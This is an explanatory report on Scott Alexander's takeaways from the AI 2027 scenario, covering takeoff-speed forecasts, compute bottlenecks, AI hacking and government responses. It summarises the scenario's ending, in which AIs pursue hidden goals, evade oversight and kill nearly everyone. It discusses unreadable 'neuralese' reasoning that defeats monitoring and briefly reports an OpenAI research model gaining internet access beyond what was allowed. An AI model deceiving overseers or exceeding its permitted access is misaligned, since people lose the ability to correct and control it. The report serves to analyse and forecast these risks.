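# Scott Alexander's "My Takeaways From AI 2027": the strategic lessons and how they have held up

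## The AI 2027 scenario and the ten lessons Alexander drew from it

Scott Alexander published the essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in April 2025. It lists ten things he changed his mind about while helping to write *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which artificial intelligence overtakes human ability in under three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project and published the story with Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean on 3 April 2025. The lessons concern how quickly AI could go from human level to far beyond it, which dangers governments would face first, how the United States and China might behave, and who would have any say in the outcome.

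AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most knowledge work about as well as people. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and takeoff is the period between the two. Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI and to test research ideas. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same compute through better methods. Kokotajlo's team estimated that it accounted for about half of AI progress, and growth in compute for the rest. An open-weight model, which Alexander calls "open-source AI", is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

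### Where the scenario came from

The scenario drew attention largely because its lead author, Kokotajlo, had written a similar one once before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year guess at the next five years of AI. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he said his method was to ask, at each stage, what the obvious next step was. He expected text-prediction models to become chatbots, and chatbots to learn to write "notes to self" on the way to an answer, which researchers now call chain of thought. He then expected groups of models to call on one another and check each other's work. He also predicted training runs costing over $100 million and a US–China fight over chips, though he put the fight in 2024 and the export restrictions came in late 2022.

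He wrongly expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps, each with its own technology, and he thought new chip factories would open sooner than they did. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander still thought the forecast could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period.

Kokotajlo said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview with him and Alexander on the day the scenario came out, that he had drafted a chapter on 2027 for the 2021 essay and deleted it. AI had started to automate AI research at that point in the story, and he found the consequences too confusing to write down. OpenAI then hired him, which limited what he could say in public. When he left in 2024, the company told him to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose his stock options. He refused, the press picked up the story,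 and OpenAI dropped the requirement for its employees. Alexander took the refusal as strong evidence of Kokotajlo's honesty, and it was one of his reasons for joining the project.

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write the missing sequel. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the first draft was from early 2024, more than a year before publication. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Larsen worked on the project full time, while Dean worked part time and produced the compute and security forecasts. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of companies and governments, and collected comments from over 100 readers.

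Alexander joined the project in October 2024 as a part-time volunteer for writing and publicity. He disclaims credit for the forecast, and compared his podcast appearance with Kokotajlo to a concerned Hollywood actor discussing a famine alongside an aid expert. Lifland similarly says that Alexander spent much less time on the project than anyone else, but adds that he rewrote several drafts, including the final one, and probably contributed a great deal to its success. The lessons therefore come from someone who learned the forecasters' reasoning by working with them and had to make it readable, but did not always agree with it.

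### The plot

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Its AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026, above all at coding, and by early 2026 they speed up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. In February 2027 China steals the leading model, Agent-2, which narrows the gap between the two countries and intensifies the race. AI surpasses the best human coders in March 2027 and the best human AI researchers in August, and reaches superintelligence in December. Along the way OpenBrain finds worrying but inconclusive signs that its AIs have goals of their own, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, development continues at full speed. The AIs build successors that share their own goals, spread through government and industry, and kill nearly everyone in 2030, once a robot economy can keep them running without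 people. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, loses a few months, and gets AI that does what its makers intend.

By Alexander's summary, even the happier ending leaves a few dozen technology executives and US officials holding most of the power. It also requires luck. Lifland said the team tried to write a version in which solving the safety problem took longer than two or three months, but could not find a plausible geopolitical situation that would allow the delay.

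### The ten lessons

Alexander presents the post as his opinions only, which the rest of the team need not share. In plain terms, it makes these claims:

1. AI will frighten governments through hacking before it frightens them through bioweapons.
2. A country that expects to lose the race to superintelligence may do something drastic, such as bombing its rival's data centers, while it still can.
3. Better algorithms alone, without more chips or new factories, could take AI from human level to superintelligence in about a year (a "software-only singularity").
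4. Open-weight models will lag too far behind to act as a check on the leading companies' superintelligences.
5. A great deal hangs on whether AIs reason and communicate in English or in "neuralese", internal number vectors that people cannot read.
6. The leaders, safety researchers and ordinary staff of AI companies will settle whether AI is safe, because nobody outside will have time to.
7. Superintelligences with money, government support and existing factories could convert industry to robot production in about a year.
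8. Governments may give AIs special economic zones, land where they can build factories free of the usual regulations.
9. AI may become more persuasive than any human.
10. Life after superintelligence depends heavily on which inventions come first, with lie detectors, superhuman forecasting and human intelligence enhancement among the candidates.

Alexander is more confident in some of the ten lessons than in others. He is skeptical of fast automation but admits he has only vague heuristics to set against the forecasters' research. He writes that the team "ended up weakly predicting" superpersuasion, and the scenario hardly changes without it. In the lesson on insiders, he suggests that safety-minded people should perhaps be joining AI companies instead of quitting them, but warns that he has not checked this advice with anyone who knows better. The last lesson consists mostly of questions.

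As evidence, Alexander points to five research supplements that the team published with the story, covering compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. He complains that many readers missed them, and credits them with turning a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution. Lifland describes a looser connection between the supplements and the story. The compute forecast came early and went straight into the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they mainly explained reasoning that the team had already acted on, though the takeoff forecast did influence the spacing between milestones. Readers can still check the arguments in these two forecasts, but the plot's dates did not come from them.

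### How the lessons depend on one another

Most of the other lessons depend on the third, which concerns the speed of takeoff. For example, the post puts open-weight models a year or two behind the leaders and has takeoff lasting a year or two as well, so when the leading company reaches superintelligence, the best model anyone can download is still at about human level or below. If takeoff lasted ten years and the lag stayed the same, open models would spend most of the decade moving through the superhuman range just behind the leaders.

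The lesson on insiders also depends on speed. Alexander expects neither a popular movement nor a new law to make much difference because there would be no time for either, whereas a decade would be enough for both. The fear of war depends on speed too, since a three-month lead over China is worth fighting about only if three months can be the difference between an ordinary advantage and a decisive one. The lessons on automation and the special zones both assume that superintelligence exists in a data center before the outside world has changed much. If AI improved slowly, it would change the economy gradually, and there would be no sudden transition to plan for.

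Politics also links several of the lessons. AI hacking gets governments involved early, and Alexander thinks this hurts open-weight models again, since their makers will face pressure to delay releases until they can show that nobody can turn the models into hackers. It also weakens the case for a pause, because few politicians would let China's automated hackers get ahead. On the other hand, some regulation may then exist by the time AI masters bioweapons. In the seventh lesson, rivalry with China is also the reason a government would readily approve the factories. Alexander imagines a choice between growing at 25% a year and growing at 50%, with a rival about to take the faster option. Superpersuasion would help the AIs get their permits, but he expects them to succeed without it.

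The lesson on AI communication depends least on speed. Unreadable reasoning would make AIs hard to monitor however fast they improved, although a fast takeoff would leave the choice of whether to allow it to a few people inside the companies. Someone who rejects the one-year takeoff can therefore largely keep the lessons on hacking and communication, and probably the one on persuasion, but has to rethink most of the others.

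### How confident the authors were

The year in the title is a mode, the single year in which the team thought AI was most likely to start rapidly improving itself. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were later. AGI could not arrive much before 2027 but could arrive decades after, and those later possibilities push the median past the mode. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story's timeline because 2027 was still his most likely year and also, Alexander admits, because changing it would have been annoying. Other members, Alexander among them, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

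Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning there is about a 20% chance that things go that fast or faster. He gave the same figure in the launch-day interview. A co-author of the scenario, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, also placed it at roughly the 80th percentile. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's website to clear up the confusion between mode and median. These estimates concern only pace, and the specific plot is much less likely, as in any story this detailed. Lifland recalled giving something like a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AIs develop.

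By June 2026, Alexander had published his own probabilities for AGI, which he defines as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no catastrophe and no international pause. He says he has not changed his mind since the scenario, which seems about right, although 2034 is at the late edge of the range he gave in 2025. He also gives even odds that the step from AGI to AI better than top human geniuses in most fields takes more than four years, an estimate that is harder to reconcile with the ten lessons.

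### How the 2025 predictions turned out

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, so 50% means half as fast. In February 2026 they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace and put the overall figure for the measurable ones at about 65%. In July they revised that figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

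In the scenario, takeoff takes up all of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from roughly the second half of 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo's February estimate was later, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in compute and research staff to slow.

Individual results varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation hit $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI's contribution to research speed was also behind the prediction, mainly because the authors had come to think their initial estimate was too high. The length of coding task that AI can complete reliably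 grew at 1.04 times the pace of a representative run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Among the qualitative predictions, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concedes that the American companies are closer together than in the scenario, with a lead of zero to two months instead of three to nine.

The authors graded their own predictions, but they do not seem to have been generous. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% in February, and they chose the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute and would have dominated the average. A bigger limitation is that the predictions covered only the next nine months. The authors describe everything up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, and the events behind Alexander's lessons nearly all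 come after that.

Outside checks broadly agree. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from autumn 2025, found that AI's skill at operating a computer was about a month late and three percentage points short of the scenario's forecast. The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by someone unconnected to the scenario, follows 53 predictions. By April 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as untestable so far. Those labels involve a lot of judgment, since the accompanying text says most of the capability predictions are running late. The tracker also reports that security developments and government involvement came early, with one AI model finding thousands of unknown software flaws about a year ahead of the scenario.

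FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is less independent, since the company's forecasters contributed to the original timelines forecast, where they were the most cautious group. They first expected AI to outdo the best human coders in 2032, then moved that date to 2031 after a year of evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025, then brought them forward by about a year and a half in early 2026.

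The scenario's clearest miss so far is its political forecast that China would start merging its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing in December. Nardo finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, where the technical forecasts held up but most of the political and cultural ones did not. This gives some reason to doubt Alexander's list, because at least half of the ten lessons are predictions about what governments and companies will do.

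## From human-level AI to superintelligence: the argument for a one-year takeoff

The software-only singularity in Alexander's third lesson, which researchers also call a software intelligence explosion, depends on a feedback loop. AIs that can do AI research improve the algorithms, which makes AI smarter and cheaper to run. The company then has more and better AIs working as researchers in the next round, using the chips it already owns. The dispute is about whether each round would go faster than the last, and whether a shortage of compute would prevent that.

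### The exchange with the skeptics

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander responds to skeptics who expect takeoff to last decades because AI needs chips and chip factories take years to build. In their view, AI would get slightly better, automate slightly more of the economy, including the factories, and use the extra chips to get slightly better again. Alexander argues that smarter researchers can get more out of the chips they have. Algorithms have supplied about half of AI progress since 2020, so if algorithmic progress became ten times faster while compute stayed fixed, AI would improve five times as fast. If the normal pace is 1, algorithms and compute growth each contribute 0.5; in this scenario, algorithms would contribute 5 and compute growth would contribute nothing.

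Skeptics object that this arithmetic treats algorithms and compute as separate. Researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments use compute. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, the researchers might be stuck waiting for compute. AIs smarter than any human researcher might need fewer experiments, but then the explosion could begin only after AI had passed human level.

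Alexander accepts that this objection is partly right. He answers that intelligence can still speed up research in many small ways when compute is fixed, for example if the same researchers think faster. He also cites a survey in which most AI researchers said that a lot of AI help, without extra compute, would make their work somewhat faster. Each gain improves the AIs that look for the next one, so the gains compound, and he says this leads to a takeoff of about a year.

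### Where the speedups come from

The numbers are in the scenario's takeoff supplement. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, start from a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but 30 times as fast and in many copies. They assume that it arrives in March 2027 and that the compute for training stops growing. For each stage after that, they guessed how long human researchers would need to reach the next one by themselves. They then ran a simulation in which AI speeds up the work, by more and more as it improves. Their median estimates were:

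| Stage reached | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Time to next stage, humans alone | Time to next stage, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, unless the coder already qualifies (15% chance) | about 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher (matches the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies) | 25 times | 19 years | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than the best human researcher) | 250 times | 95 years | about 2 months |
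| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | – |

The median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the story. The 80% range runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so a one-year takeoff is only the middle of a wide range. FutureSearch's forecasters gave slower medians of about seven months from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher and a year for the next stage.

The fivefold speedup shows what Alexander means by small gains. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster, but researchers also spend time choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and discussing the results. The AI coders help mainly by making better use of the chips. With code ready almost at once, the company can put all its compute behind the most promising project for a while (a speedup of 1.5 to 3 times). It can also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times), catch bugs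 in advance and stop failing runs early (1.2 to 2 times), and test more in each run (1.1 to 1.5 times). Kokotajlo and Lifland then reduce the estimate slightly because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. These guesses multiply to 5.8, which they lower to 5.

For the superhuman researcher, the same method gave a speedup of 417 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and turned to surveys. In the survey closest to Alexander's description, from an earlier report, five current or former employees of leading AI companies were asked in March 2024 to imagine 30 AI copies of everyone at their company, each working 30 times as fast. Their estimates ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace of progress, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered all progress, and algorithms account for half. They then multiplied by 2.5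 because the AIs would all be as good as the company's best researcher, and got about 24. However, the question allowed compute to keep growing at its recent rate, so it doesn't quite match Alexander's description, in which compute is fixed.

Their other estimate started from the views of six AI safety researchers, who typically thought they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Someone who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work, so the net speedup is 30 times 22%, or about 7. Adjustments for extra copies, better researchers and lack of diversity together raised the speedup to 26.

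The two estimates agree, but they are not independent. Both use the same 2.5 multiplier for talent, which comes from eight friends of the forecasters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who were guessing about working conditions nobody has experienced. Kokotajlo and Lifland call some of the polls informal and nonscientific, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. They argue that nobody has enough evidence to forecast takeoff without such judgment.

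### Returns to research effort

Economists start from the history of research instead, and measure how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They call their measure the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done in a field doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good does twice as much research per month. Each doubling of quality requires total research to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so it takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the previous doubling. But AI now does that work twice as fast, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the last.

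That factor is below 1, and progress accelerates, whenever r is greater than 1. At r = 1.5 it is 0.79, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. At r = 0.8 it is 1.19, so after the same first doubling the next three take about 14, 17 and 20 months, and progress slows.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more general definition of r. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The paper defines r as λ/β, where λ measures how strongly progress responds to adding researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last. This equals the simpler formula when λ is 1, meaning that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Under both definitions,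 successive doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

The evidence is historical estimates from three subfields of AI research, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging these gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The calculation starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for software's contribution to training efficiency. Progress would then reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that r stays at these levels and that nothing else slows progress.

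A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though large groups usually duplicate some of each other's work. But with λ at 1 and the same r, the calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17, so the conclusion does not depend much on λ. The value of r matters more, and it is very uncertain. Of the three 90% ranges, only the one for language models lies entirely above 1. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to algorithms may have come from compute. On the other hand, the estimates mostly leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training.

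Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

These calculations of r leave out the skeptics' main objection, that AI researchers would run short of compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how serious this would be, using 27 yearly data points from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. It estimates how strongly the companies shifted from people to compute in response, which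 economists call the elasticity of substitution. Extra researchers can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, fixed compute limits research however many AI researchers there are.

Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which would make a software-only explosion plausible. Their alternative version assumes that experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models, so progress depends on how many such experiments a company can afford. The estimate is then about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms do not help either, because they make the experiments and the leading models more efficient in the same proportion.

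The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a serious problem for the alternative version, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The baseline is also uncertain, since its estimate drops to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. Which version is right depends mainly on whether researchers can learn what works in the largest models from much smaller experiments. A year later, Chan and colleagues still considered the evidence mixed and said that settling the question would require more data.

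Another objection, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is that the usual models, including those of Kokotajlo's team, add up all research into a single quantity, so that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. In such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks.

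Each condition has its own r, which again has to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates an r of 3.45 for capability, based largely on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold, because AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grows by a factor of about 2.4. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too noisy and come from the past. The more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since its r is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

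Kokotajlo's team had partly answered this objection ten months earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the main driver of an explosion is "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, which adding mediocre researchers could not do. Tadepalli acknowledges that the paper's model leaves out both superhuman research taste and compute for experiments. Leaving out taste makes an explosion look less likely than it is, while leaving out compute makes it look more likely.

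### How the forecasts of takeoff have changed

The AI Futures Project published that model in December 2025 to replace the scenario's timelines and takeoff models. By then an outside critic had examined the timelines model part by part, and the team had responded and made corrections. The new model forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

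The team also became less confident in a one-year takeoff. The scenario's supplement had given roughly even odds of getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence within about a year. In December 2025, Lifland put the chance at 30% within one year and 60% within three. He started from an "automated coder", which is slightly weaker than a superhuman coder, and this may explain part of the drop. The model gave 26% and 43%, and he raised both figures mainly because it left out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates.

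Faster progress in 2026 did little to change this. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that when Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates forward early that year, the median for AI that matches top experts at almost everything moved about as much as the median for the automated coder. Takeoff would therefore start sooner but last about as long. That summer, the AI Futures Project added to its model the time it takes to train a new AI with the improved algorithms, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Training time matters because a large run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A one-year takeoff has room for about four such runs in a row, unless companies can keep improving the same model or make training much faster.

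Alexander now considers a one-year takeoff much less likely than the lesson suggests. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that the step from AGI to AI beyond the top human geniuses takes less than one year, even odds that it takes more than four, and a 75% chance that it takes less than ten. He also sets a stricter test, AI that could produce a century's worth of new technology in one year if it controlled enough labs and factories, and gives even odds that this arrives within ten years of AGI.

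Alexander's reason is that Kokotajlo's shorter timelines seem to need a multi-step argument for why compute bottlenecks will not slow algorithmic progress, and he "can't entirely wrap [his] head around" it. He calls the speed of AI's self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, and says it could fizzle out for lack of compute or "go vertical". The research leaves the same question open. A one-year takeoff is a serious possibility, but Alexander and Lifland both now consider a longer one more likely.

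### After takeoff: factories, persuasion and forecasting

Alexander's main example of how fast automation could happen is Willow Run, a bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers and existing factories to draw on. Alexander expects superintelligences to have all of these, and notes that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers combined, excluding Tesla. AI 2027 concludes that superintelligence could do in one year what took wartime officials three, but Alexander doubts this.

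Special economic zones would come slightly later. Existing car plants with human workers would probably make the first robots, and the AIs could then build new factories on empty land, even in a desert.

Alexander's 2026 odds also imply slower adoption. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them, and 50% within ten years. He expects regulation to cause most of the longer delays.

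Alexander argues from the bell curve of human charisma that AI could become more persuasive than any person. If human charisma were close to a natural limit, many people would be bunched together just below it. Instead, a few people such as Bill Clinton stand far above everyone else, as Usain Bolt does in sprinting. This suggests that the best human persuader is only the luckiest draw from a large population. The argument doesn't show how much better AI could be, though. Persuasion also depends on the listener, and people's resistance could set a limit not far above Clinton.

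One of the "key technologies" Alexander hoped for in his last lesson is AI that forecasts moderately better than the best humans. People could use it to predict whether an arms race would end well or what a deal with China would lead to. AI forecasters matched the top humans in 2026, so this technology is already close.

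## Hacking as the first alarm, and what it did to open models

Alexander expected hacking to frighten governments before bioweapons did because AI was already improving especially fast at coding, hacking requires no lab supplies or dangerous chemicals, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists.

*My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts five consequences: intense pressure on governments to step in, restrictions on open models, competition with China weakening the case for a pause, AI companies being treated as a strategic industry, and some regulation being in place before AI could produce bioweapons. Alexander did not expect full nationalization, but thought the companies would end up in "the same bucket as uranium miners".

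### From Mythos to the encryption warnings

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model only to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

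The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already noticed the trend. It tracks the length of the longest hacking tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models beat even the revised projections.

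In May, President Trump canceled a signing ceremony for an executive order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the National Security Agency (NSA) use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

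Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) says the administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received clearance for a broad launch in early July. The restrictions on Anthropic also eased, and by October it was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for special access.

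According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the administration also began deciding in July which companies would get the newest models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied in the report that the government approves releases. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

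By then six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

AI's hacking ability kept improving. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest one in every completed run, without human help. The network in that test had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time.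 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and took about five hours.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions, or how well the models would do against an alert security team.

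In a joint statement with OpenAI the same week, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them to the government and restricted access to the details. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

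The public warnings had been confusing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that on 2 December the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, then joined two other government bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Their statement announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

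### How the predictions turned out

Alexander was right that hacking would alarm governments first. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, traces the June order to the Mythos announcement. Alexander's point about coding has held up particularly well, because Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. The number of hackers in the world mattered less than he expected, because the government reacted to a company's tests of its own model, not to a wave of attacks.

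The evidence on biology is more mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This supports Alexander's view that physical work is an obstacle, but the trial tested only beginners using mid-2025 models.

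Anthropic was more worried about its newer models. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached Anthropic's risk threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Biological risk may soon become a political issue, as hacking already has.

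Pressure on governments to step in led to export controls less than ten weeks after the Mythos announcement. Conner, who writes for a left-leaning think tank, considers the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, because companies saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

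AI companies have also become a strategic industry in the sense that Alexander meant. They remain private, but the government has applied export controls to their products, as it does with nuclear materials, and the NSA tests their models. But fear of hacking may not fully explain how the government has treated Anthropic. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with the company since February, two months before Mythos, and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk".

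Alexander's prediction about pausing is harder to judge. Trump's reason for canceling the May ceremony was almost exactly the argument Alexander expected, and the companies used a version of it to defend their cryptography research. But OpenAI did pause some work. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had announced a two-week pause of some training in August.

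In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, but it had not become law by December. Hacking has made the US government less willing to slow AI down in general, but it has not ended calls for a pause. If the report about the NSA is correct, fear of hacking even led one agency to ask for a pause in a single field.

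The last prediction, that a framework would be ready before AI mastered bioweapons, has only half come true. The government now has a process for seeing new models before release, and could extend it to biology. But the June order defines covered models by their hacking ability and does not mention biology. It is not known whether the unpublished framework goes further. No legislation explicitly authorizes the process either, so a future administration could easily drop it.

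### How far behind open models are

Open models were supposed to suffer most from the alarm over hacking, but Alexander's main argument against them was that their lag of a year or two would be about as long as takeoff.

In a 12-month takeoff, open models that stay 12 months behind the leaders will have only just reached the level at which takeoff began when the leaders reach superintelligence. If they stay 4 months behind instead, they will be where the leaders were in month 8, two thirds of the way through.

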